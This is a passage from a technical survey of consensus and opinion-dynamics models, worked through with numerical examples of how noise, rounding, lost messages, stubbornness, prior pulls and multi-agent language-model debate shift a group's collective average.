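Fagnani and Zampieri calculated the error of one-sided gossip exactly. Let V be the variance of the starting values, with n as the divisor. If each agent speaks as often as it listens, the final value has variance

qV / (q + (1 − q)n).

With q = ½ this is V/(n + 1). For two agents at 80 and 20, V is 900, which gives the 300 found above. For twenty agents, half at 80 and half at 20, the standard deviation is 6.5 points. The formula does not depend on the shape of the network, although the shape strongly affects how long agreement takes.

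In broadcast gossip, all of a speaker's neighbours hear the message and move toward it. Aysal, Yildiz and colleagues studied this method in *Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus* (2009) because a radio signal reaches several sensors at once and no sensor has to reply. They proved that the agents reach consensus with probability one, and that the expected consensus value is the starting average when every agent is equally likely to speak and all links are mutual. Fagnani and Frasca, in *The asymptotical error of broadcast gossip averaging algorithms* (2010), extend the result about the expected value to one-way links, provided that each agent has as many listeners as agents it listens to.

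Broadcasting can remove the benefit of a large population. If every agent hears each message and moves halfway toward the speaker's value, each broadcast also moves the average halfway toward that value and halves every agent's distance from the average. The first few speakers therefore largely decide the outcome, and the variance of the final value is V/3 for a group of any size, as it was for two agents.

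If each message reaches only a few agents, the collective average drifts less in larger populations. Fagnani and Frasca ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found that the mean squared error was roughly proportional to the number of neighbours divided by the number of agents. Frasca and Hendrickx later proved an upper bound of this form. With q = ½ and at most d listeners per message, the variance can't exceed dV/(n + d).

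The table gives the standard deviation of the final value, in points, for groups that start half at 80 and half at 20 and move halfway each time.

| Who hears each message | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Two neighbours in a ring | at most 9.0 | at most 4.2 | at most 1.3 |
| Everyone | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Whether agents react to the same message matters more than how many update at once. When all agents update together but each picks its speaker independently, Frasca and Hendrickx obtain the same limit, V/(n + 1), as when one listener updates at a time. They suspect that correlation between updates determines the error, but leave a general proof to later work.

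Their bounds hold at every step and don't depend on how fast the agents converge. The proof shows that a weighted sum of the average's squared displacement and the remaining disagreement never grows in expectation. The expected squared displacement can therefore grow only as the expected disagreement shrinks, so the initial disagreement limits it, and the average stops moving once the agents agree.

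### Errors in every reply

Errors in the replies are different because they continue after the agents agree. Suppose each agent computes its weighted average correctly but then states a number that is off by a random error eᵢ(t), and the others act on that number:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + eᵢ(t).

Let the errors be independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Under doubly stochastic weights the averaging leaves the collective average alone, so each round adds only the mean of the n errors, which has variance σ²/n. After t rounds the average has taken a random walk with

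variance = tσ²/n.

With 20 agents, errors of 5 points and 80 rounds, the variance of the collective average is 80 × 25/20 = 100, and its standard deviation is 10 points. Yazici and colleagues' discussions also had 20 agents and 80 rounds, but the 5-point error is only an illustration. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the standard deviation, and quadrupling the number of rounds doubles it.

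A group can wander like this while appearing settled. Chen and colleagues report that under such noise the agents' distances from their current average level off at a finite size, while the average itself is a random walk without limit. If each of the 20 agents takes the plain mean of all the stated values, the agents stay about 5 points from their common average in every round, even after that average has moved by 10 or 20. (On a scale from 0 to 100 the walk can't continue forever, and cutting off answers at the ends pushes the average back toward the middle.)

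The formula depends on several conditions:

- **The error has to feed back into the discussion.** If only the experimenter misreads the replies, by the same 5 points, the error in the last round's average is 5/√20, or 1.1 points, however long the discussion lasts.
- **Influence has to be equal.** With fixed unequal weights, the π-weighted average takes the random walk, and its variance is tσ²Σᵢπᵢ². If one of the 20 agents has half the influence and the others share the rest equally, the standard deviation after 80 rounds is about 23 points instead of 10.
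- **The agents have to err independently.** Copies of one language model may well misread the same phrase in the same way. If any two agents' errors in a round have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 22 points, and adding more agents soon stops helping.

Biased errors, by contrast, add up in one direction. A bias of half a point per round is a tenth of the random error in the example, but after 80 rounds it has moved the average by 40 points. This drift grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the random walk grows with the square root of time, so the drift exceeds it after five rounds. A larger population doesn't reduce the drift from bias.

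Repeated runs can distinguish random drift from a systematic shift. In this example, the mean final value over 25 runs has a standard error of 2 points, so a 40-point shift would be unmistakable, but a single run that ends 10 points from its start is very weak evidence of a systematic shift.

Agents can limit the random walk by giving incoming messages less weight over time, which also shrinks the noise that comes with them. In *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks* (2007), agents that do this reach a random consensus whose expected value is the starting average, and whose squared error is bounded by a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights, and with them the 5-point errors, fall as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the standard deviation of the collective average never exceeds 1.4 points. A half-point bias that shrinks in the same way still adds up without limit, but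 slowly, reaching 2.5 points after 80 rounds.

### Rounding to whole numbers

An agent that can state only whole numbers makes a small error in most rounds. Nedić and colleagues note that rounding to the nearest whole number can prevent agreement. If two agents at 50 and 51 each move a quarter of the way toward the other, they reach 50.25 and 50.75, round back to 50 and 51, and never agree.

Nedić and colleagues therefore study rounding down, which does guarantee consensus under their conditions for doubly stochastic weights. However, it biases the average downward, because each round can lower it by up to one rounding step. Finer steps shrink the bound on the total error almost in proportion.

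Rounding down to coarse steps can lower the average drastically. Nedić and colleagues construct a worst case, adapted here to a seven-point scale. Six agents start at 1 and six at 7, so the average is 4. The six agents at 1 meet one agent at 7, and all seven take the plain mean, 13/7, which rounds down to 1. These seven then meet the next agent at 7, and the process repeats until everyone is at 1. Each meeting uses doubly stochastic weights, which preserve the average, so the drop from 4 to 1 comes entirely from rounding.

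Agents can round their values without changing the average. Nedić and colleagues describe a whole-number gossip method by Kashyap and coauthors that preserves the average at every step. One way is for each pair to split its total as evenly as whole numbers allow, so that 50 and 53 become 51 and 52. Exact agreement may then be impossible. If 20 agents have a total of 1,010, the closest they can get is ten agents at 50 and ten at 51.

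Agents can also round at random, for example turning 50.3 into 51 with probability 0.3 and into 50 otherwise. The expected rounding error is zero, so the average is a martingale when the weights are doubly stochastic. Pilgrim (2018), in *Source Coding Optimization for Distributed Average Consensus*, cites a proof that groups using random rounding can reach consensus on one of the permitted values with probability one. Each rounding error has a variance of at most ¼, so with 20 agents and 80 rounds the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of at most one step. One step is a hundredth of the range on a scale from 0 to 100 and a sixth of the range on a seven-point scale.

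### Lost messages

A lost reply makes a two-sided exchange one-sided, which can shift the average even when the weights are fixed. In the line of three agents with Metropolis weights, starting at 90, 50 and 10, the average normally stays at 50. If A's first message to B is lost and B keeps the missing weight on its own value, B drops to 36.67 and the average falls to 45.56.

When every message is equally likely to be lost and listeners handle the gap in this way, the expected weight matrix is still doubly stochastic, so the error is random, with no preferred direction. Frasca and Hendrickx (2013) argue in *Large network consensus is robust to packet losses and interferences* that the mean squared error caused by losses and interference has an upper bound inversely proportional to the size of the network.

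Unequal message loss causes drift. An agent whose messages often fail to arrive has less influence than the weights alone would give it. Software that records a missing message as zero does more damage because it also pulls values toward zero. In the example, B would drop to 33.33 and the average to 40.

### Push-sum

Push-sum recovers the exact average from one-way messages. Iutzeler, Ciblat and Hachem (2012), in *Analysis of Sum-Weight-like algorithms for averaging in Wireless Sensor Networks*, credit the method to Kempe. Each agent keeps two numbers, a sum s and a weight w, and follows these steps:

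1. Set s to the starting value and w to 1.
2. When speaking, divide both numbers into the same shares, keep one share and send the others.
3. When listening, add the received amounts to your own s and w.
4. Report s/w as the current estimate.

Since agents only pass amounts to each other, the total of the sums stays at n times the starting average, and the total of the weights stays at n. The ratio s/w corrects for unequal activity because an agent that has received a lot has both a large sum and a large weight.

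Suppose agents A and B start at 80 and 20 and take turns speaking, with A first. The table compares push-sum, in which the speaker gives the listener half of each of its two numbers, with one-sided gossip, in which the listener moves halfway to the speaker's value.

| Step | Speaker | One-sided gossip: A, B | Push-sum: A's s and w | Push-sum: B's s and w | Push-sum estimates: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
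| 0 | – | 80, 20 | 80 and 1 | 20 and 1 | 80, 20 |
| 1 | A | 80, 50 | 40 and 0.5 | 60 and 1.5 | 80, 40 |
| 2 | B | 65, 50 | 70 and 1.25 | 30 and 0.75 | 56, 40 |
| 3 | A | 65, 57.5 | 35 and 0.625 | 65 and 1.375 | 56, 47.3 |
| 4 | B | 61.25, 57.5 | 67.5 and 1.3125 | 32.5 and 0.6875 | 51.4, 47.3 |
| Limit | | 60, 60 | | | 50, 50 |

One-sided gossip ends at 60 because A spoke first, while push-sum ends at 50. Along the way, the average of the push-sum estimates rises to 60 after the first step and falls to 48 after the second. An experimenter who recorded only the estimates would see a drift that later disappears.

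Iutzeler and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks exponentially when the random communication patterns are independent from step to step, every agent keeps part of what it holds at each step, and messages can eventually travel from any agent to any other. The agents don't need to know the network or their influence, but they must do exact arithmetic. A speaker must know how many agents will receive its message, so that the shares it keeps and sends add up to one, and a listener must add the amounts it receives instead of averaging them.

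A lost message can therefore shift the value the agents agree on. If A's first message is lost, half of A's sum and half of its weight are lost with it. The remaining sum is 60 and the remaining weight is 1.5, so the agents agree on 40.

### Rescaling the starting values

The other repair, dividing each starting value by nπᵢ, gives the agents no extra arithmetic once averaging begins. But someone must know the whole weight matrix, compute π from it and send each agent its nπᵢ, which Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis list as a drawback. They also warn that agents with very little influence get very large starting values, which can cause numerical problems.

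Dividing each agent's starting rating by nπᵢ can push it off the scale. In a group of 20 where one agent has half the influence and the rest share the other half equally, nπᵢ is 10 for the central agent and about 0.53 for each of the others. An ordinary agent with a rating of 80 would have to start at 152 on a scale that ends at 100. Rescaling also makes agents disagree at first even if they all began with the same value, whereas in push-sum they would report that value throughout.

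When exchanges are random, rescaling corrects only the expected result. In the pair where A speaks twice as often as B, nπᵢ is 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so rescaling changes their starting values from 80 and 20 to 60 and 30. The expected consensus returns to 50, but a single run can end anywhere between 30 and 60.

### Returning to the starting value

Random displacement also disappears if agents keep moving back toward their own starting values. Morral, Bianchi and Fort (2014), in *Success and Failure of Adaptation-Diffusion Algorithms for Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks*, study agents that alternate between averaging with others and taking a small step to reduce a private objective function. If each agent's function is its squared distance from its own starting value, the step moves it back toward that value. If the steps shrink like 1/t and the weights are doubly stochastic in expectation,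 the theorem implies that the agents agree on the exact starting average with probability one, even if only listeners move.

The steps shrink slowly enough to keep correcting the average, but fast enough for the agents to agree. Each agent has to remember its starting value and follow the same schedule of steps. If the expected weights give some agents more influence than others, Morral and colleagues divide each agent's step by its influence, which again requires knowing π.

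## Updates that are not linear averages

Agents don't have to average with fixed weights. An agent might ignore values too far from its own, limit how far it moves in one round, take a median, or keep returning to some value of its own. Many such rules have no fixed weight matrix, so there are no column sums to check once and for all. But a simpler test works for any rule. If m(t) is the collective average in round t and uᵢ is the distance agent i moves in that round, counting downward moves as negative, then

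m(t+1) − m(t) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

The average stays the same in a round exactly when the changes in the agents' values sum to zero. Linear averaging with a doubly stochastic matrix guarantees this for any starting values. Some nonlinear rules, but not all, also guarantee it.

### Equal and opposite moves

The easiest way to guarantee that the average stays fixed is to make the moves on each link cancel. Suppose agent i responds to each neighbour j by moving aᵢⱼh(xⱼ − xᵢ), where aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link and the response function h turns a difference into a move. Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub (2021), in *Consensus Dynamics and Opinion Formation on Hypergraphs*, show that the average is kept if the links are symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ) and h is odd (h(−d) = −h(d)). The two agents on a link then move by equal and opposite amounts. Laplacian weights are the special case h(d) = εd, but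 h can also flatten out for large differences.

Such flattening is useful when agents can only move so far at a time. In *Consensus protocols for networks of dynamic agents* (2003), Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed a class of nonlinear protocols for such agents. The average can drift if the limit applies to each agent's total move rather than to each link. In the earlier line of three agents, suppose A is in the middle at 90, B and C are at 50 and 10, and each link pulls its two agents toward each other by a third of the gap. Without a limit, B rises by 13.33, C rises by 26.67, and A falls by 40. With a limit of 10 points on each link, B and C rise by 10 each and A falls by 20, so the average stays at 50. With the same limit on each agent's total move, B and C still rise by 10 each but A falls by only 10, so the average rises to 53.33.

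The average can move even when two agents use the same update rule, if that rule isn't odd, meaning that an agent moves by different amounts toward values equally far above and below its own. Suppose each agent moves halfway toward a higher value but only a quarter of the way toward a lower one. If A is at 80 and B is at 20, A falls to 65 and B rises to 50, so the average goes from 50 to 57.5. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both values approach 60.

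A and B also agree on 60 if A starts at 20 and B at 80. Swapping the starting values reverses a drift caused by unequal influence but not this one, so the swap alone can't distinguish a lopsided response from a prior pull. Shifting both starting values can, because a strong prior pull would take the pair to the same value from both starts. Here, lowering both starting values by 20 points, to 60 and 0, also lowers the agreed value by 20 points, to 40.

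*Nonlinear consensus protocols with applications to quantized systems* (2016) also assumes odd responses when it proves that agents with two-way links converge.

A nonlinear response doesn't necessarily change where a group ends up. *Consensus Problems in Networks of Agents under Nonlinear Protocols* (2008) applies a function h to the agents' values instead of to the differences between them, so an agent responds to h(xⱼ) − h(xᵢ). If h is strictly increasing and the network is strongly connected, the agents agree on an influence-weighted mean of their starting values, and the weights depend only on the links. With the equal weights used earlier, A, B and C would still end at 55.71 for any such h if they adjusted continuously, so all of that drift comes from unequal influence.

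### When agents respond to groups

Symmetric links are no longer enough to preserve the average if an agent's response to one neighbour depends on the values of others. Neuhäuser and colleagues study agents that interact in groups of three. Agents j and k pull agent i toward them, and the strength of the pull depends on how far apart the values of j and k are. For example, two neighbours who agree might be more persuasive than two who don't.

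Suppose three agents hold the values 0, 0 and 90. Each moves halfway toward the mean of the other two if those two agree, but only a quarter of the way if they are 90 apart. The agent at 90 drops to 45 because the other two are both at 0. For each agent at 0, the other two are at 0 and 90, so it moves a quarter of the way toward their mean of 45 and rises to 11.25. The average of the three falls from 30 to 22.5.

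Neuhäuser and colleagues simulated 100 agents, with every possible group of three interacting. When 80 agents started at 0 and 20 at 1, the average fell below its initial 0.2 if agreeing pairs had more influence, and rose toward 0.5 if disagreeing pairs did. The average did not change if agreement had no effect on influence, or if half of the agents started at 0 and half at 1.

The drift can reverse direction if an agent's openness depends instead on its distance from the group's mean, as it does in another of their models. With 80 per cent of the agents at 0 and the rest at 1, the mean is 0.2, so the majority are 0.2 away from it and the minority are 0.8 away. If distant agents are less open, the majority moves more in total and the average rises toward the minority. Both models are socially plausible (one as peer pressure, the other as a preference for like-minded groups), so the direction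 of the drift would be hard to guess from a general statement that agents "prefer agreement".

### Ignoring distant values

In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore others whose values are too far from their own. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen agents compare values and, if the gap is within a confidence bound, each moves the same fraction of the way toward the other. As *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes, this preserves the pair's mean for every step size. The model is pairwise gossip, except that pairs outside the bound keep their values, so the collective average stays constant.

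The agents often settle into several clusters instead of agreeing, but the average of the clusters, weighted by size, is still the starting average. Lorenz (2007) reports in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that in the large-population version of the model, a bound of at least half the scale is enough for all agents to converge on the starting average.

This requires every agent to have the same bound. Suppose A, at 80, accepts gaps of up to 70 points, and B, at 20, accepts gaps of up to 50. Only A moves, to 50, and the average falls from 50 to 35. Lorenz points out that unequal bounds can make a whole population's average drift toward an extreme. That could happen if the agents near one end of the scale had the smallest bounds.

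In the Hegselmann–Krause model, which Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, explored largely by simulation, every agent takes the plain mean of all the values within its bound, including its own. Here equal bounds don't protect the average. Take four agents at 0, 10, 20 and 20 with a bound of 10:

| Round | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 20, 20 | 12.5 |
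| 1 | 5, 12.5, 16.67, 16.67 | 12.71 |
| 2 | 8.75, 12.71, 15.28, 15.28 | 13.00 |
| 3 | all 13.00 | 13.00 |

Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Continuous-time average-preserving opinion dynamics with opinion-dependent communications*, explain the cause of the drift, which is the same as in French's line. Two agents within range of each other can have different numbers of neighbours, so they give each other different weights. In the first round, the agent at 0 hears two values and gives the agent at 10 a weight of 1/2, but the agent at 10 hears four values and gives the agent at 0 a weight of only 1/4.

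Sources disagree about whether this model conserves the average. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) states that it does when all agents can potentially hear each other, and cites a 2005 derivation. According to Lorenz, that derivation relied on a starting distribution symmetric around its mean, and the 2005 paper mistakenly left out that the result doesn't hold in general. The four agents above are a counterexample to the 2007 claim, since only the confidence bound stops any of them from hearing the others. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* (2014) lists the fact that the average isn't conserved among the reasons the model is hard to analyse.

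Lorenz's claim that the average is conserved *only* from symmetric starts is slightly too strong. Agents at 0, 0 and 9 with a bound of 10 all move to the plain mean, so their average stays at 3. A symmetric start does guarantee conservation, because every move above the mean has a mirror image below it. A simulation with evenly spread starting values will therefore tend to show little drift, even though the rule can cause it.

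Replacing the mean with a sum keeps the average constant. In the model of Blondel and colleagues, each agent moves continuously at a speed equal to the sum of its differences from the agents within range. Each difference contributes equal and opposite amounts to the two agents' moves, so the average doesn't change. In a version with discrete rounds, where each agent moves by a quarter of that sum, the values 0, 10, 20 and 20 become 2.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 17.5, and the average is still 12.5. Blondel and colleagues prove that their agents settle into clusters, so the agents may not all agree.

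An update rule can reduce weights gradually with distance instead of cutting them off. Probine and colleagues consider a model that multiplies the weight on each neighbour by exp(−γ|xᵢ − xⱼ|), then rescales each agent's weights to sum to one. The multiplier is the same in both directions, but rescaling can make two agents' weights on each other unequal. Suppose three agents at 0, 0 and 90 start with equal weights on everyone, and a distance of 90 halves a weight. The agents at 0 move to 18 and the agent at 90 moves to 45, so the average falls from 30 to 27. This happens because the lone agent has two distant neighbours and each of the others has only one, so after rescaling it puts more total weight on them than they put on it.

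### Medians and geometric means

If three agents state the values 0, 0 and 90 and each adopts the group's median, all three end up at 0, and the average drops from 30 to 0 in one round. The two agents at 0 don't move, so nothing offsets the third agent's drop from 90.

People usually choose the median because it resists outliers, but it can also turn a small imbalance into a large drift. If eleven of 20 agents are at 20 and nine are at 80, their average is 47 and their median is 20. If two of the agents at 20 were at 80 instead, the average would be 53 and the median 80. The averages in the two cases differ by 6 points at the start and by 60 after one round in which every agent adopts the median.

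Geometric averaging suits quantities that people compare by ratio, such as prices or population estimates. Two agents at 10 and 1,000 who take the geometric mean both move to √(10 × 1,000) = 100. Their ordinary average falls from 505 to 100, but the mean of their logarithms stays the same. In base 10, the logarithms are 1 and 3 before the exchange and 2 and 2 after it.

The same method works for any increasing function f. If agents average f(x) instead of x, using doubly stochastic weights, they preserve the mean of f(x). *Distributed Consensus in Networks of Dynamic Agents*, by Bauso, Giarré and Pesenti, uses this idea to design protocols and shows that agents can agree on a chosen function of their starting values if that function stays constant as their values change. The functions it covers include every generalised mean of order p, which averages the p-th powers and then takes the p-th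 root. For 10 and 1,000, order 2 gives 707, order 1 gives the ordinary mean of 505, and order −1 gives 19.8. Unless the agents already agree, orders below 1 lower the ordinary average and orders above 1 raise it.

When agents state probabilities, the result depends heavily on the scale they use for averaging. Suppose one agent gives a claim a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5. If they average the probabilities, both end at 0.745. If they average the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), both end at about 0.91. An experimenter who recorded only the probabilities would see the average drift upward by more than 0.16, even though the agents had equal influence and no bias toward the claim.

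### Agents that hold on to their starting values

Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, extended DeGroot averaging to agents that are partly attached to where they began. As Hegselmann and Krause write it, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)),

where gᵢ is agent i's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. With gᵢ = 0 for everyone, it is the DeGroot model.

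If all agents have the same stubbornness g and the weights are doubly stochastic, averaging the equation over the agents gives

m(t+1) = g·m(0) + (1 − g)·m(t).

Since m(t) starts at m(0), it stays there, but the agents generally don't reach agreement. For example, if A and B start at 80 and 20, with g = ½ and both otherwise taking the plain mean, they settle at 65 and 35, and their average is 50 throughout.

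Yang writes out the settled values as a series, which shows what stubbornness does when the weights are not doubly stochastic. For a common g above zero, they equal

g[x(0) + (1 − g)Wx(0) + (1 − g)²W²x(0) + …].

This is a mixture of all the rounds the same group would go through under plain DeGroot averaging, with the most weight on the early ones. If the average doesn't drift in any of those rounds, it doesn't drift in the mixture either. If it does drift, stubbornness usually reduces the drift. For example, the equal weights that move the average of A, B and C from 50 to 55.71 under plain averaging move it only to 53.08 when g is ½.

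Unequal stubbornness is a separate cause of drift. The simplest case is a group in which everyone takes the plain mean of all the values. At rest, xᵢ = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)m, and averaging this over the agents gives

m = (g₁x₁(0) + … + gₙxₙ(0)) / (g₁ + … + gₙ).

The final average is the mean of the starting values weighted by stubbornness. If agent A starts at 80 with a stubbornness of 0.6 and agent B starts at 20 with a stubbornness of 0.2, the average moves from 50 to 65, even though the two agents give each other equal weight. As with unequal influence, the average does not move if stubbornness and starting value are uncorrelated.

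This formula depends only on relative stubbornness, so if A has a stubbornness of just 0.01 and B has none, it puts the final average at 80. Both agents end there because A is always pulled slightly toward its starting value and nothing pulls B back toward its own. The average is only 51.5 after ten rounds and takes 138 rounds to get halfway, so a short experiment would probably miss the drift.

Hegselmann and Krause state that, given enough positive weights, a group with some stubborn agents reaches consensus if and only if all the stubborn agents started with the same value. They also repeat a four-agent example from Friedkin and Johnsen, in which agents that start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The average rises from 52.5 to 67.5. The third agent never moves, and the others each give it more weight than they give any other agent. Under plain DeGroot averaging with the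 same weights, all four would end at 75, so the other agents' attachment to their own starting values limits the drift.

### One agent that never moves

If one agent in a DeGroot network never changes its value, all the others converge to that value, as long as each hears it directly or through a chain of other agents. The fixed agent's share in the influence vector is one, and every other agent's is zero. The drift is the difference between the fixed agent's value and the starting average, regardless of the group's size.

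Group size affects the speed of the drift. Suppose one of 20 agents stays at 80 while the other 19 each adopt the plain mean of all 20 values every round. The fixed value has a weight of 1/20, so their mean closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to 80 per round and half of it in about 13.5 rounds. With 1,000 agents, closing half the gap takes 693 rounds.

Agents can avoid converging to a fixed agent's value if the weight they give it shrinks quickly enough. Hegselmann and Krause give an example with two agents, where A never moves and B averages its value with A's. If B's weight on A shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, B still converges to A's value. If the weight shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, B converges to the point halfway between its starting value and A's. With A fixed at 80 and B starting at 20, the average of the two goes to 80 in the first case and to 65 in the second.

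### A steady prior pull

A prior pull acts like a never-moving agent that everyone can hear but nobody can see. Let p be the value toward which the model tends and η the share of each update that goes to it:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − η)(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + ηp.

The fixed agent has exactly this effect on the 19 agents just described, with p = 80 and η = 0.05. Nobody could tell from their values alone whether they were averaging with a fixed agent or had the tendency built in.

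If the weights are doubly stochastic, the averaging part contributes m(t) to the new average, so

m(t+1) = (1 − η)m(t) + ηp.

Subtracting p from both sides shows that the gap between the average and p shrinks by the same factor every round. After t rounds,

m(t) = p + (1 − η)ᵗ(m(0) − p).

As t grows, the last term vanishes, and so does the influence of the starting average. Any steady pull, however weak, eventually brings the average close to the value it pulls toward. The table shows a group whose average starts at 50, with a pull toward 80.

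| Pull η | Rounds to close half the gap | Average after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 52.9 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 79.5 |
| 0.20 | 3.1 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

This drift continues after the agents agree. If every agent takes the plain mean of the group, they all agree after one round, at 51.5 when η is 0.05, and then move together toward 80. In one-sided gossip and bounded-confidence models, agents stop moving once they agree. An experiment that ends as soon as the agents agree would record 1.5 points of drift and miss the remaining 28.5.

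Pokharel and Dantu prove that Friedkin–Johnsen updates can't take agents outside the range of their starting values. The same is true of plain averaging and of the median, geometric and bounded-confidence rules above. Leaving the range therefore points to a prior pull or to errors in the replies. Staying inside it doesn't rule out a prior pull, because p may lie there too.

### When starting values also hold the agents back

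Agents may be subject to a prior pull and attached to their starting values at the same time. Probine and colleagues combine the two in one rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = λₐ(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + λ₀xᵢ(0) + λ_b p,

where λₐ is the weight on averaging, λ₀ the weight on the agent's own starting value, and λ_b the weight on the prior pull. The three weights sum to one. Under a doubly stochastic W,

m(t+1) = λₐm(t) + λ₀m(0) + λ_b p.

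When the average settles, m(t+1) and m(t) are equal. Calling that value m and using 1 − λₐ = λ₀ + λ_b gives

m = (λ₀m(0) + λ_b p) / (λ₀ + λ_b).

The group's average settles between its starting value and p, at a point determined only by the ratio of λ₀ to λ_b. With m(0) = 50 and p = 80, equal weights give 65, and a λ₀ twice as large as λ_b gives 60. The weight on averaging affects how fast the group's average settles but not its final value. Yang derives the same result in different notation and uses it for the test that compares final averages with starting ones.

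If λ₀ is zero, the formula gives p, in line with the earlier result. Whether agents remember where they started therefore makes a large difference. An agent that puts 90 per cent of its weight on its *current* value delays the drift but doesn't limit it, because its current value drifts too. Probine and colleagues' fits to language models give λ₀ of at most 0.04 and λ_b between 0.17 and 0.37.

### Why equal influence does not remove the pull

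Doubly stochastic weights equalise the agents' influence, so the moves caused by averaging sum to zero. The moves caused by the prior pull sum to nη(p − m) whatever the weights are, so the collective average can still drift.

When agents remember only their current values, the weights don't affect where they end up. Under any row-stochastic W, the largest distance of any agent from p falls each round to at most (1 − η) times its previous value, so every agent ends at p, whether or not the agents have equal influence. Dividing the starting values by nπᵢ doesn't prevent this, because it changes only m(0), whose effect fades over time. Adding agents doesn't prevent it either, because n doesn't appear in the formula for m(t).

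A group can still appear free of drift if it starts at p. This can easily happen by accident when p is near the middle of the scale and the starting values are spread evenly around it.

Agents may also have different values of p. In Pokharel and Dantu's version, each agent moves toward its neighbours in every round and also moves toward its own hidden anchor bᵢ by βᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ). The agents form a ring in which each hears one other, so the moves between neighbours sum to zero. When the agents stop moving, the anchor moves must also sum to zero. If all the βᵢ are equal, the final average is therefore the plain mean of the anchors, wherever the agents started. Mixing models whose anchors lie on opposite sides of the starting average could cancel the drift, but only for that starting average. If half of the agents have an anchor of 20 and half have an anchor of 80, the group will finish at 50 whether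 it starts at 50 or at 30.

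## Mathematical models of agents that debate or read selectively

Under the rules described so far, agents exchange numbers and read every message sent to them. In multi-agent debate, a common way of using language models, agents each choose one of several possible answers to a question, read one another's answers and choose again. The collective average is then the mean of the agents' probabilities of giving the correct answer, so upward drift makes the agents more accurate.

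### Debate as an urn

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) represent an agent's belief as a set of positive counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. (Strictly, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities that sum to one, and then uses them to draw its answer. Averaged over the first draw, the probability of a correct answer is 3/5.) After each round, the agent tallies the answers of everyone it reads, including itself, and adds the totals to its counts. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

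Write pᵢ(t) for agent i's belief in the correct answer, Sᵢ(t) for the total of its counts, and dᵢ for the number of agents it reads, itself included. Given the counts in round t, its expected next belief is

E[pᵢ(t+1)] = (Sᵢ(t)pᵢ(t) + Σⱼ pⱼ(t)) / (Sᵢ(t) + dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the agents it reads. If those agents' mean belief equals pᵢ(t), the right-hand side is simply pᵢ(t). This is the martingale theorem of Choi and colleagues: an agent's expected belief stays where it is as long as it equals the mean belief of the agents it reads.

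Suppose five agents with counts of 3 and 2 all read each other. If three of them answer correctly, everyone's belief stays at 0.6. If four do, it rises to 0.7, and if two do, it falls to 0.5. The expected number of correct answers is three, so the expected belief is still 0.6.

The theorem depends heavily on the model's assumptions that a correct answer and a wrong one each add one to a count, and that an agent cannot recognise the better argument. The lack of expected improvement follows from these assumptions, and experiments are needed to test whether real debates behave the same way.

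### When the population keeps its average

The theorem's condition has to hold in every round. Choi and colleagues show that it does if identical agents all read each other. It can fail in a ring. Suppose four agents each read themselves and their two neighbours, and each starts with a count of 1 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If only the first agent answers correctly, their beliefs in the correct answer become 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The third agent's belief should then rise, because it is at 0.2 and the agents it reads average 0.33.

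The population's average can stay put even so. Choi and colleagues prove this for agents with equal total counts that all read each other. The same conclusion holds more widely, by a derivation that is not in their paper. Suppose every agent has the same total S, all links are mutual, and each agent reads d agents, counting itself. Adding up the expected beliefs gives

Σᵢ E[pᵢ(t+1)] = (S Σᵢ pᵢ(t) + d Σⱼ pⱼ(t)) / (S + d) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t).

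The factor d appears because d agents read each agent. Every total therefore grows by d, so the totals remain equal and the argument also holds in the next round. In the ring, the expected beliefs after another round are 0.4, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, and their mean is still 0.35. The mean is preserved because the expected weights again meet the column-sum condition. Each agent in effect puts a weight of 1/(S + d) on each agent it reads and the rest on itself, which makes the expected weights doubly stochastic.

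If all agents start with the same belief, the expected average stays constant on any network, because each expected belief is a weighted average of equal numbers. Regular links and equal totals matter when the starting beliefs differ. Suppose agent A has a belief of 0.8 with a total count of 8, agent B has a belief of 0.2 with a total count of 2, and they read each other. After one round, their expected beliefs are 0.74 and 0.35, so the expected average rises from 0.50 to 0.545. A moves less than B because its total count is larger, much as a more stubborn agent would.

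### Debate against a simple vote

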